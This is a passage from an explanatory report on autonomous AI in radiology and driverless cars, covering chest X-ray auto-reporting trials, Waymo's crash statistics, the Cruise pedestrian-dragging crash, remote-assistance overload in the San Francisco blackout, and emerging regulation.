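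*Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (Plesner, Müller and colleagues, 2023) tested a commercial product on 1,529 chest X-rays from four Danish hospitals. The radiology news site AuntMinnie identifies the product as Oxipit's ChestLink. The program's only task was to pick out normal X-rays with high confidence. Three chest radiologists had determined which X-rays were actually normal.

The program classified 1,090 of the 1,100 abnormal X-rays as not clearly normal, a sensitivity of 99.1%. It classified one of the 617 with critical findings as clearly normal. The hospitals' own reports mentioned an abnormality in only 72.3% of the abnormal X-rays and 93.5% of the critical ones, although a radiologist may sometimes leave out a harmless old scar on purpose.

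To be this careful, the program had to leave most of the X-rays to people. It cleared 120 of the 429 normal X-rays, or 7.8% of all the X-rays in the study. It also cleared ten abnormal ones, including one critical case that matters more than the other nine. Ten of the 130 patients it would have reported as normal were therefore abnormal, a selective risk of 7.7%. That sounds much worse than a sensitivity of 99.1%, but both figures describe the same ten mistakes. Most X-rays in these hospitals were abnormal, so even a tiny share of them made up a noticeable part of the few that the program cleared.

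A follow-up from Plesner's group, *Using AI to Identify Unremarkable Chest Radiographs for Automatic Reporting* (2024), shows the price of each step in sensitivity. This time the researchers counted X-rays with only minor, harmless changes among those that software could clear, and tried three thresholds on 1,961 patients. The last two columns follow from their figures:

| Sensitivity | Harmless X-rays cleared (of 730) | Important findings missed (of 1,231) | Selective risk |
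|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 179 | About 1 | 0.6% |
| 99.0% | 344 | About 12 | 3% |
| 98.0% | 385 | About 25 | 6% |

Moving from the strictest threshold to the middle one saves 165 more readings and adds about 11 missed findings, or one for every 15 readings saved. Moving to the loosest saves only 41 more readings and adds about 12 or 13 missed findings, or about one for every three readings saved. That last step would be hard for a hospital to justify unless missed findings did very little harm or radiologists were very expensive.

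Missed findings also differ in how much harm they do. HCPLive reports that when the researchers set the program to miss as many important findings as the radiologists' reports did, its misses were critical for 2.2% of patients, compared with 1.1% for the radiologists. Plesner attributes the difference to radiologists interpreting an image with the patient's situation in mind, which the program does not do. Plesner therefore argues that a program that issues normal reports by itself has to be more sensitive than a radiologist. Matching the radiologists' overall error rate would make patients less safe. At stricter thresholds the program did better than the hospitals' reports, but it was tested on archived X-rays. According to RSNA, the North American radiology society, Plesner wants a trial in live use before hospitals adopt the method widely.

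Nash and colleagues point out that studies define "normal" differently, and that an X-ray considered normal for an older patient with chronic lung disease may not be normal for a healthy young one. A correct description of the image can also lead to a wrong decision about the patient. A lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss may need a CT scan even if the X-ray shows nothing, but a program that analyzes only the image has no basis for recommending one.

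Oxipit's product was the first of its kind to be approved for reporting X-rays that show no abnormalities without a human involved. The approval was a CE mark, which manufacturers need to sell a medical device in the European Union. UK regulations on medical radiation require a human operator to sign off each report, so Nash and colleagues conclude that autonomous reporting is currently illegal in the UK. Data-protection law would also give patients a right to refuse a fully automated decision, and it is not settled whether the manufacturer or the hospital is responsible for a mistake. In a survey that Nash and colleagues cite, 80% of respondents supported AI in radiology, but only 5% supported it without a human.

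### Checking the scans that nobody read

Radiology departments normally find mistakes by comparing one reading with another. A second radiologist disagrees with the first, or someone looks up an old scan and notices a shadow that is not in the report. If nobody reads the scans that the software clears, most of these comparisons stop. Nash and colleagues doubt that voluntary accident reports would make up for this loss, because hospitals report so few problems with medical devices. They propose that radiologists read a random sample of the cleared scans.

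If radiologists check *n* random scans and find no mistakes, they can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 3 ÷ *n*, or 1% for 300 scans. A sample of 300 would be enough to notice that a program had started making many mistakes, for example after a hospital bought a new X-ray machine. At the loosest of Plesner's thresholds, about 6% of the cleared X-rays had an important finding, so a sample of 300 would contain around 18 such X-rays.

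Rare mistakes are much harder to find by random checks. In AITIC, Transpara cleared 19,917 mammograms, and 11 of them showed cancers that double reading found. A check of 5% of the cleared images, about 1,000 mammograms, would include half a missed cancer on average, and more often than not would include none. The radiologist doing the check might also overlook a cancer, as one of the two readers did in 10 of the 11 cases. Showing with 95% confidence that the error rate is no higher than 11 in 19,917 would require checking about 5,400 mammograms and finding no mistakes.

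A hospital could find more mistakes per scan checked by choosing scans that score just below the threshold, where mistakes are usually more common. It would still need to check some scans with very low scores to find the mistakes the program makes with the most confidence. Checks also have to start again when the software changes, and Vara updated its AI models three times in less than two years during PRAIM.

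For mammograms, a cancer registry can help with this. Lång and colleagues matched the women in MASAI with a regional registry, and the same method can show which women with a low score later developed cancer. This takes two years, but it covers everyone and does not depend on a radiologist spotting anything in the old image. Chest X-rays can show dozens of problems, and no single registry would record them all.

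### How much time it saves

Hovda, Holen and Hofvind (2026), in *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, collected figures from all 16 breast centres in Norway and found that radiologists spent only 9% of their time reading screening mammograms. They spent the rest on patients with symptoms, biopsies, consensus meetings and follow-up examinations. Reading the images of about 247,000 women in 2024 took 6.5 years of full-time work, out of some 71 full-time positions. If AI replaced one of the two readers, the share of time spent on reading would fall to 4.5%.

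In this estimate, a reading takes about a minute and a recall about an hour, so each extra recall takes as long as about 60 readings. If Norway's recall rate rose from 3.2% to 5.5%, the extra examinations would take more time than the AI had saved. By the same figures, the AI would save no time overall at a recall rate of about 4.9%.

AITIC's results look less impressive on this basis. The AI strategy avoided 39,834 readings, or about 660 hours at one minute each. The 220 additional recalls would take about 220 hours, a third of the time saved. If the unread images were as quick to read as those tagged normal in PRAIM, which took 39 seconds on average, the recalls would cancel about half of the time saved.

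Radiologists may not spend the saved hours on the difficult images. Gommers suggests in AJMC (2026) that they could use the time for other clinical tasks, which could shorten waiting times. That may well do more good than looking longer at a mammogram. But radiologists would then give the difficult images the same attention as before, so any improvement in reading them would have to come from the software's marks and alerts.

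### Why screening is favourable ground

The hard cases in these studies went to specialists who already read such images for a living. The Swedish radiologists read the same kind of image on the same kind of screen as before, and did not have to learn a new task or take over one halfway through. Twelve of the 16 read at least 5,000 examinations a year. The trial lasted less than two years, so it could hardly show whether they will stay as good if they see fewer normal images.

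The radiologists also had time. A radiologist who is unsure can ask for a consensus meeting or recall the woman for another image. When the software fails, radiologists can read the case as they did before, and little is lost. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, a study in Aberdeen, shows how often that can happen. An old coding error kept the images of 4,992 women, 29% of the total, from reaching the AI, and the AI did not read those of another 1,260 because they fell outside its criteria. Radiologists were reading all the mammograms in the routine way, so these women still got their results. The same failure rate would be serious in a programme that had already let half of its radiologists go.

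Finally, screening programmes find out whether they were right, because women return for the next round and doctors record the cancers that appear in between. This let MASAI show that its lone readers were not missing many more tumours, and it would also let a programme notice if the arrangement stopped working. Chest X-rays meet these conditions only in part. Specialists can read the doubtful ones, but a hospital may never learn what happened to a patient whose X-ray the software cleared.

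## Are driverless cars safer for staying within set limits?

A driverless car is already moving in traffic when it meets something it cannot handle, so its operator must decide in advance where it may drive and what it should do if those limits fail. The robotaxi company Waymo has far fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the same areas, and driving in easier conditions probably explains only a small part of the difference. But that record covers only crashes, and a driverless car can also cause harm by where and how it stops.

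### How operators set and widen the limits

An operational design domain can be very specific. The European Commission's (2021) working draft of rules for driverless urban shuttles lists the minimum visibility in fog, the heaviest rain and the deepest water in which a vehicle may drive, along with limits for snow, wind, brightness and temperature.

Route-planning software can keep a car on approved streets, but the car must monitor the weather and its own equipment as it drives. Cruise, a robotaxi company, sorted its cars' faults into five "degraded states", according to investigation reports that Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator. In the first state, for the mildest faults, a car kept working until the end of the day. In the second, it finished its trip, under stricter limits if necessary. In the third, it pulled over. In the fourth, it slowed gradually while steering away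 from places such as intersections, and in the fifth, it stopped quickly in its own lane.

Operators widen the domain step by step. Waymo opened its service in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023. Before releasing a new version of its system, the company tests it against set criteria and compiles a safety case, an evidence-backed argument that the car is safe enough to drive without a human driver. The company can check that judgement against crash statistics only after the release.

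### Who takes over at the limit

The engineering association SAE International grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 3, the car drives itself but can prompt a person in the driver's seat to take over. At Level 4, which includes robotaxis, the car must reach a safe stop by itself, so nobody needs to sit there.

UN Regulation 157 covers a Level 3 system that keeps a car in its lane. When the system reaches its limits, it issues a transition demand, which tells the driver to take over, and turns off any film on the car's displays. It keeps driving and, unless something has failed severely, gives the driver at least ten seconds to respond before it begins to stop the car. The original rules allowed speeds up to 60 km/h. An amendment in force since January 2023 raised the maximum to 130 km/h, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157*. At that speed, a car covers about 360 metres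 in ten seconds.

Ten seconds is plenty of time to brake. An analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent, among the reports Cruise filed, cites research in which most drivers responded to an obvious hazard within 1.5 seconds. But a driver who looks up from a film must first work out what the other cars are doing. The hard case therefore goes to a licensed driver who was not watching the road in the minute before it. A Level 4 car avoids this problem, but it must choose a safe place and time to stop with no driver on board to check its choice.

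### Waymo's record

Waymo regularly updates a comparison of its cars with human drivers. By the end of June 2026, the cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company's percentages imply that they had about 183 crashes with a reported injury, while human drivers would have had about 1,024, a reduction of 82%. For crashes with a serious or fatal injury, the figures are 3 and 58, a reduction of 95%.

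Three is a small number, but chance can't explain the gap. A standard calculation for rare events gives 95% confidence intervals of 85% to 99% fewer serious crashes and 79% to 85% fewer injury crashes. Both intervals assume that the human crash rate is known exactly, although it is only an estimate.

The reduction varies by type of crash. These are the main types of injury crash in Waymo's data:

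| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles colliding at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| One vehicle hitting another from behind | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Vehicles travelling side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | −82% |

Rear-end crashes make up almost half of the remaining crashes. *Rise of the machines*, a study by Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (July 2026), found that Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did. Waymo's cars were also hit from behind 40% less often, but that difference could be due to chance.

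Waymo's own researchers made the comparison using methods they had published in peer-reviewed journals, and the company publishes the underlying data. Since June 2025, its website has focused on the most severe outcomes (Waymo, 2025), which is reasonable because people often fail to report minor crashes. Readers can still download the rates for minor crashes.

Insurance claims offer a check that does not depend on police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of 25.3 million miles by Waymo and the reinsurance company Swiss Re. Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers in general and 90% fewer than people driving recent models with modern safety features, so newer cars explain little of the difference.

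### How much depends on the human benchmark

To estimate how often human drivers would have crashed, Waymo starts with police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, leaving out freeways. It then weights each part of a city by the share of Waymo's miles driven there, because crash rates are usually higher on dense city streets. For injury crashes, it also adjusts for the estimated 32% that nobody reports to the police.

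Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, read 736 reports of crashes involving Level 4 vehicles and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. They counted 64 crashes that met this standard in Waymo's first 50 million driverless miles, up to the end of 2024. That is 1.28 per million miles, 68% lower than the human rate of 4.06 (confidence interval 60% to 75%). The study is independent, but it relies on Waymo's mileage figures, and two of the researchers had helped Waymo researchers write a checklist for such comparisons.

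The two analyses differ most over San Francisco. Waymo puts the human rate there at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS analysis by Teoh and colleagues puts it at 1.27. Waymo's adjustment for unreported crashes explains a factor of about 1.5. Much of the rest probably comes from geography, since the IIHS figure covers Oakland and other surrounding areas, while Waymo's gives most weight to the streets its cars use most. Adjusting the IIHS figure for unreported crashes raises it to about 1.9. Waymo's own rate of 0.67 is 90% below the company's benchmark but only about 64% below the adjusted IIHS figure. Waymo's cars still have a lower crash rate than human drivers on this much less favourable benchmark, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

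Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes of all kinds in San Francisco was only 35% lower than the human rate. Waymo's cars had just 25 such crashes there, so the true reduction could be anywhere from 4% to 58%.

### Do easy conditions explain the difference?

A driverless car can look safer than human drivers just because it drives in easier conditions. Suppose people have 3 crashes per million miles in ordinary weather and 12 in storms, and drive a tenth of their miles in storms. Overall, they average 3.9 crashes per million miles. A robotaxi that doesn't operate in storms but is otherwise as good as people would average 3, which looks like a 23% improvement.

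For this effect to explain all of Waymo's 82%, more than four-fifths of the human crashes in the benchmark would have to happen in conditions that its cars avoid. Bad weather cannot account for that many, since only 5% of human crashes in the IIHS data happened on wet roads. Waymo's cars also drive at night: 41% of their crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human crashes. The company does not adjust for time of day, which may make its cars look worse than they are, because crash rates are higher late at night.

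Other differences do favour Waymo. Nearly half of its cars in the IIHS crashes were empty, which left fewer people to injure. This can't be the main explanation, because crashes in which an airbag went off also fell by 82%, and airbags inflate whether or not anyone is inside. The human benchmark also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so the gain may be smaller if a robotaxi replaces a sober taxi driver. Waymo knows of no public data that would allow this comparison.

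The record also applies only to the places and the company it comes from. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has already mapped. Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, where its cars have driven relatively few miles. When a company enters a new city, its record elsewhere can hide a problem there. If Waymo drove 5 million miles in a new city and had injury crashes there as often as human drivers do, its overall reduction in those crashes would fall only from 82% to about 81%.

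Other operators publish little or no mileage data, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the mix of crash types across all operators, which doesn't require mileage. This can show which types of crash are unusually common, but not whether a company's cars crash more or less often than human drivers do.

### Trips refused and roads blocked

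Waymo's figures cover only the miles its cars drove. Neither the company's comparison nor the IIHS study includes trips the service declined because the destination was outside its service area or the weather was too bad. Those passengers might have driven themselves, found a taxi or stayed at home. If they would have driven without Waymo, the refusal doesn't change their risk, and total risk can still fall because of the trips Waymo did take. A service that takes people out in the afternoon and closes during an evening storm could do more harm, because they must then find another way home in the storm.

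Crash counts also omit much of the harm that a stopped car can do. The comparison includes only crashes in which something touched the Waymo car, so it leaves out a collision between two other vehicles swerving around a stopped Waymo. It also leaves out cases where a Waymo car blocks a fire engine or illegally passes a school bus without hitting anyone. Human drivers cause such problems too, but they rarely all stop at once, as robotaxis did during a San Francisco blackout.

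These harms would have to be large to cancel the benefit. Waymo's cars avoid about 3.1 injury crashes per million miles based on the company's figures, or about 1.2 based on the IIHS figures. But a single delayed ambulance can lead to a death, so cities should count blockages instead of assuming they are minor.

### A safe stop that dragged a pedestrian

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a woman crossed a street in central San Francisco against the signal and stopped in the lane next to a Cruise robotaxi. A human driver in a Nissan hit her and fled. The impact threw her in front of the robotaxi, which had nobody inside.

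*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs what happened next, using reports that Cruise commissioned from Exponent and the law firm Quinn Emanuel. The robotaxi had tracked the woman for more than half a minute. Its software predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but did not account for that possibility. She entered the robotaxi's lane 0.78 seconds before it hit her. Immediate braking would have prevented the impact, though few human drivers could have reacted that fast. The robotaxi hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her with a front wheel, and stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact.

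The car moved again a twentieth of a second later. Cruise had programmed its cars to pull out of traffic after some collisions and reach a minimal risk condition. The car dragged the woman about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. It stopped only because her trapped body made a wheel spin, which triggered a degraded state. Otherwise, it might have dragged her as far as 100 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

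Exponent traced the decision to three errors, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. The software was wrong about where the woman was, which part of the car had hit her, and where the car itself was. Exponent also concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without checking.

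The car's limits did not prevent this. It was driving below the speed limit in a city where Cruise had permission to operate, and it was not in a degraded state before the crash. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, but by then the car was already pulling over.

Koopman suspects that Cruise chose this design partly because its stranded cars had drawn heavy criticism for blocking traffic. Stopping in the lane and pulling over both carry risks, and the right choice depends on what the car may have hit. If driving on with a person trapped underneath does 1,000 times as much harm as blocking a lane for a minute, the car should wait whenever the chance that someone is trapped is above one in 1,000. Cruise's software had treated the object in front of the car as a possible pedestrian, so the chance was far higher than that. Koopman recommends that after a collision the car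 wait briefly for remote assistance, and that it not move at all until it has located every nearby pedestrian, including anyone underneath it.

Cruise left the dragging out of its first two reports to the federal crash database, which also supplies Waymo's crash counts. Even a complete report would have added only one injury crash to the total, the same as if the car had not moved again.

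## What happens when a driverless car asks a person for help?

A collision happens too fast for a distant person to prevent, as the Cruise crash showed. Robotaxi companies employ remote staff for slower problems, such as a blocked street or a traffic light that has gone dark. In remote assistance, the car sends a question, a person sends back advice, and the car goes on driving itself. The hard case reaches a person, but that person may be thousands of miles away and has only seconds to look at it. Remote staff answered too late in San Francisco in December 2025 and gave a wrong answer in Austin three weeks later.

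### How remote assistance works

According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), a car's software sends a request when it meets an ambiguous situation, and a remote assistance agent replies with information or a suggested path. The software can use the advice or reject it. Nobody at Waymo watches a car continuously. After replying, the agent returns to a pool and takes the next request, whichever car it comes from.

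Interiano (2026) told US Senator Edward Markey in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that Aurora's driverless trucks use the same division of labour. If nobody answers a truck's request for help, the truck is meant to make a safe manoeuvre by itself, such as pulling off the freeway.

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 agents on duty at any time for some 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. About half of its agents work in the Philippines and the rest in Arizona and Michigan, according to Waymo's letter to Markey. A more experienced team, based only in the United States, deals with collisions and the police. Agents must hold a driver's licence, pass a test for each type of request they handle, and retrain every six months.

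One agent for 43 cars may be enough on a normal day. Some requests are as simple as checking whether a passenger has left the car dirty, and Waymo says its cars resolve the vast majority of requests before an agent answers. The median one-way signal delay between a car and an agent is 150 milliseconds for US centres and 250 milliseconds for centres abroad. On average, advice arrives within "a matter of seconds" of the request, including the agent's thinking time.

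But the average wait can be short even when a few waits are very long. If 99 answers take five seconds each and one takes ten minutes, the average is about 11 seconds. Whether a long wait matters depends on what the car does in the meantime. Waymo's letter describes a car that stays in control and keeps making its own decisions. At some dark traffic lights, though, the cars decided to stand still until someone replied.

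### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights began to fail around noon. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a human agent to confirm that it is safe to proceed. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*.

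For about five hours, there were few problems. Then, around 5 pm, the number of requests rose far above usual and answers slowed. Some cars stood waiting at intersections. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm. In a filing to the state's utilities commission, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars had driven in the affected area between noon and 11 pm and had made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more.

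That count includes stops in ordinary traffic jams, as Waymo points out, and in more than 96% of cases the car drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the other cars, at least 63 according to SFCTA, the city's transportation authority. The authority also reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout.

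The Voice of San Francisco reports from a March 2026 hearing that city dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. The mayor eventually reached Waymo's chief executive directly. The surge in requests from cars had also slowed the hotline, so the people who most urgently needed the cars moved had to wait.

Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* reported that experts at first suspected the blackout had cut the cars off from the mobile network. Waymo later blamed the backlog of requests. It had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution when it had far fewer cars, and they had caused no trouble in smaller outages. Koopman, who reconstructed the Cruise crash, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. A car that is unsure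 about an intersection probably should check before crossing it, but hundreds of cars did so at once, which caused the trouble.

### Why staffing for an average day fails

Suppose 70 agents answer requests for help from 3,000 driverless cars, and each answer takes 30 seconds. The agents can then handle 140 requests a minute. On an ordinary day, each car asks for help once an hour, which makes 50 requests a minute and keeps 25 agents busy. If the cars run into difficulties independently of one another, there will rarely be more than about 70 requests in any minute. A manager looking at months of such days would conclude that 70 agents were plenty, and might even cut a few.

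If something now makes every car ask for help once every ten minutes, the cars send 300 requests a minute, and the queue at first grows by 160 a minute. It levels off only because a waiting car sends no new requests. Once 1,600 cars are standing still, the other 1,400 send 140 requests a minute, which is the most the agents can answer. Each car then waits more than 11 minutes for an answer that takes an agent 30 seconds to give.

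Keeping up would take 150 agents, and on an ordinary day 125 of them would have nothing to do. No company will want to pay for that. Staffing for average demand works when hard cases are independent, because when one car needs help, most others usually don't. It fails when the cases are correlated, meaning one cause produces many at once. Each delay can then also do more harm, because traffic can drive around one stopped car, but several can block an intersection.

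The real overload was probably more complicated. Even if all 7,000 crossings had fallen within a single hour and each had produced a request, agents would have received only about 117 requests a minute. At 30 seconds per request, 70 agents could have answered 140. The answers may have taken longer than 30 seconds, or the cars may have sent many other requests because the streets were jammed. Waymo also sends each request only to agents certified for that type, and perhaps too few were certified for this one.

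Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, suggests in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that a poor system for sorting and assigning requests can also make delays spiral beyond what a staff shortage alone would cause. The order of the answers mattered because some robotaxis were blocking others, and a car told to go couldn't move if the car in front was still waiting for its own answer.

### What Waymo changed

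Waymo now gets an automatic alert when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, so it can react sooner than it did that evening. It can also mark a region as blacked out and send that information to its cars. Wang (2026) reports in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* that a Waymo manager told the city's hearing that cars with this information don't need to contact remote assistance at dark traffic lights.

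This second change raises coverage by making a hard case routine. It removes the human check along with the queue, which seems reasonable for dark signals, since the cars had already crossed so many. But it fixes only the problem Waymo has already had. After an earthquake, the cars might send hundreds of requests for help with rubble or fallen power lines, and a map of the blackout would not resolve those. Koopman told Axios that the blackout was a preview of an earthquake, and recommended that Waymo hold mock disaster drills with city officials.

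Other remedies would work whatever the cause of the surge. Bilal Mahmood, the city supervisor who called the hearing, wanted Waymo to be able to bring in many more staff in an emergency. Zoox, a robotaxi company that also replied to Markey, monitors how busy its remote staff are and says it will make fewer robotaxis available if necessary. That costs some fares, but it keeps potential requests in line with the number of people who can answer them. A company has to cut back early, though. Waymo took almost an hour to suspend its service after requests surged, partly because it wanted passengers to finish their trips.

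Cars could also wait for help somewhere harmless. Smith argues that a car that pauses in a traffic lane, where a human driver would not, has not reached a proper minimal risk condition. It might then belong at Level 3, where a car depends on a person to take over, rather than Level 4. If every Waymo car had been able to wait at the kerb, the late answers would mainly have delayed passengers. A car in a jammed intersection may be unable to reach the kerb, so it would need to decide whether to pull over before entering.

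### "Is this a school bus with active signals?"

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is loading children. At about 7:55 am on 12 January 2026, a school bus in Austin was loading children with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. An empty Waymo car coming from the opposite direction stopped for it. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, describes what happened next in its preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

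Three cars with human drivers passed the bus. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" After a fourth car passed, an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. The car behind it followed. Nobody was hurt.

The agent made a plain mistake in daylight and clear weather. Markey's office has asked whether the agent held a US licence and whether a slow connection delivered outdated images. Neither explanation seems likely, because the agents with foreign licences work in the Philippines and Waymo's US centres have its fastest connections. An agent who saw several drivers pass the bus might have concluded that it wasn't loading, but this is a guess. The NTSB has not yet determined the cause.

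People will sometimes give wrong answers, so the design of the question has to allow for that. This question combined two, so "no" could mean either that the vehicle was not a school bus or that it was a school bus with its signals off. A single answer could also release a car that was already behaving safely.

Even when agents are usually right, a single "No" can leave a substantial chance that children are boarding. Suppose that 900 out of 1,000 such questions concern a bus that really is loading, and that agents answer 98% correctly whether or not the bus is loading. They will wrongly say "No" for 18 of the 900 loading buses and rightly say "No" in 98 of the other 100 cases. So 18 of the 116 "No" answers will be wrong, or about 16%. That risk is far too high for the car to drive on when it could wait a minute or two for the bus to leave.

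Waymo guards against bad advice by letting the car's software reject it. This can work when the car's sensors contradict the agent. In a video that Waymo cites, an agent suggested a path, but the car held back because a cyclist was about to cross it. The safeguard is weaker when the car asks about something its software can't determine, such as whether a bus has active signals, because the software then has little basis for overruling the answer.

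Waymo could ask about the bus and its signals separately, offer "not sure" as an answer, and require a second agent to agree before the car moves. It could also have the car wait until the bus drives off, without asking anyone. Each option would make some cars wait behind parked buses longer than necessary, but that delay would do little harm. Waiting would be a poor rule for dark traffic lights, where a long wait blocks the street and the signal may stay dark all night.

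### Cars that apparently did not ask

Most of the reported school bus violations seem not to have involved remote agents. Austin's school district documented 19 violations, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). In one, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street. Schools in Atlanta recorded six more. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of car safety, says the defect behind the violations could make a car slow or stop for a bus and then pass it.

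These look like cases where the car was wrong but confident, and so didn't ask a person for help. Better remote staff or clearer questions wouldn't prevent them. The car has to recognise the bus's signals, or at least be unsure enough to stay where it is.

Waymo finished installing new software on the affected cars on 17 November 2025 and filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles in December. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a query covering 2,895 vehicles into whether that fix had worked. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), citing the agency's filing, reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after the new software was in place.

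This is a bad sign, but the fix may still have helped. Much more of the school year fell after 17 November than before it, so most of the incidents could have happened after that date even if the rate of violations fell. NHTSA has not published the total. Better software for recognising buses might not have prevented at least one of the later violations, on 12 January, because it followed a wrong answer from a person.

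Waymo says it has received no school bus citations since March 2026, according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026). This is somewhat encouraging, but schools were closed for part of that time, and a violation leads to a citation only if someone notices it and acts on it. Human drivers also pass stopped buses, as five did that morning in Austin. A fair comparison would use the number of violations per bus encountered, for Waymo and for human drivers on the same streets.

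### The number that seven companies withheld

In February 2026, Markey wrote to seven companies with questions about their remote staff. All seven declined to disclose how often those staff help their vehicles, according to Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. They were more open about what staff can do and, in most cases, about latency, the time a signal takes to travel between the vehicle and the person:

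| Company | One-way latency | What remote staff can do |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Not disclosed | Advise |
| May Mobility | 100 to 140 milliseconds, 500 at worst | Advise |
| Motional | 300 milliseconds to the agent, 80 back | Advise |
| Nuro | 200 milliseconds | Advise |
| Tesla | Not disclosed | Advise, or drive at up to 10 mph as a last resort |
| Waymo | 150 milliseconds in the US, 250 abroad | Advise; a US team can also prompt a stopped car to creep off a fast road |
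| Zoox | 333 milliseconds at worst | Advise |

Markey's office treats these delays as a serious danger. It cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving unsafe, but acknowledges that nobody has established how much delay is dangerous for remote assistance. An extra tenth of a second hardly matters when a car drives itself while it waits for advice. The delays that blocked San Francisco's streets lasted minutes and happened because requests were waiting in the queue. Latency matters more for Tesla, whose staff can take over the driving, but only once the car is moving at 2 mph or less.

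The companies give different reasons for keeping secret how often their cars ask for help. Waymo called the figure a trade secret that would reveal its engineering progress to competitors, and added that the raw number is not very informative because the cars resolve most requests themselves. May Mobility argued that companies count such sessions differently, so a comparison could mislead. Motional disclosed only that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and account for about 6% now.

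Waymo and May Mobility have a point, because a car that asks for help often may simply be cautious. If regulators counted every request as a failure, companies would have a reason to make their cars ask less, even in front of a school bus. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from working out how large a surge in requests 70 agents can handle. They could do so if they knew how many requests arrive in a normal hour and how long each takes. San Francisco's supervisors asked for the ratio of remote staff to cars at their hearing, and Waymo's representatives declined to give it, although the company had published both numbers two weeks earlier.

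The longest waits and the share of wrong answers would be more useful figures. Markey also asked about crashes and near misses to which remote advice had contributed. Motional said it had none. Waymo said this information was also confidential.

Waymo has shown that it can release such data. In January 2026, it refused to tell California's utilities commission how many of its cars had stalled in the blackout (Axios, *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*, 2026). Three weeks later, it voluntarily disclosed the 1,593 stops but reserved the right to keep such figures confidential in future.

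### Rules for remote staff

California adopted the most detailed rules so far on 28 April 2026. Companies must train and certify their remote assistants, who also need a valid driver's licence. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles confirmed to legislators that a foreign licence is acceptable, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Waymo can therefore keep using its agents in the Philippines.

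Several of the rules would have helped in the blackout. Since July 2026, companies have had to answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds. Local officials can close an area to driverless cars, and companies must direct their cars to leave it within two minutes of the order. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) adds that the department can now limit the size of a company's fleet for safety reasons. Before, it could only suspend or revoke a permit, which it was reluctant to do.

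However, the 30-second limit applies to calls from emergency officials, not to requests for help from cars. A company could meet the limit by staffing its hotline well and still leave hundreds of cars waiting at intersections.

The new reporting rule has a similar gap. Companies must report each time a car gets stuck in a traffic lane, and whether several got stuck at once, but a stop counts only if someone has to retrieve the car or drive it away. More than 1,500 of the 1,593 stops in the blackout ended without either, so Waymo would not have had to report them under this rule. The utilities commission collects data on stops of two minutes or more, but Waymo claims confidentiality for its regular reports.

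No federal standards cover remote assistance. Markey has asked NHTSA to investigate the companies' practices and announced a bill that would regulate where remote staff work, their qualifications, latency and reporting. In July 2026, the federal government was developing safety requirements for how driverless vehicles behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders* reports that the Department of Transportation also urged developers to stop their vehicles from getting in the way of police, fire engines and ambulances.

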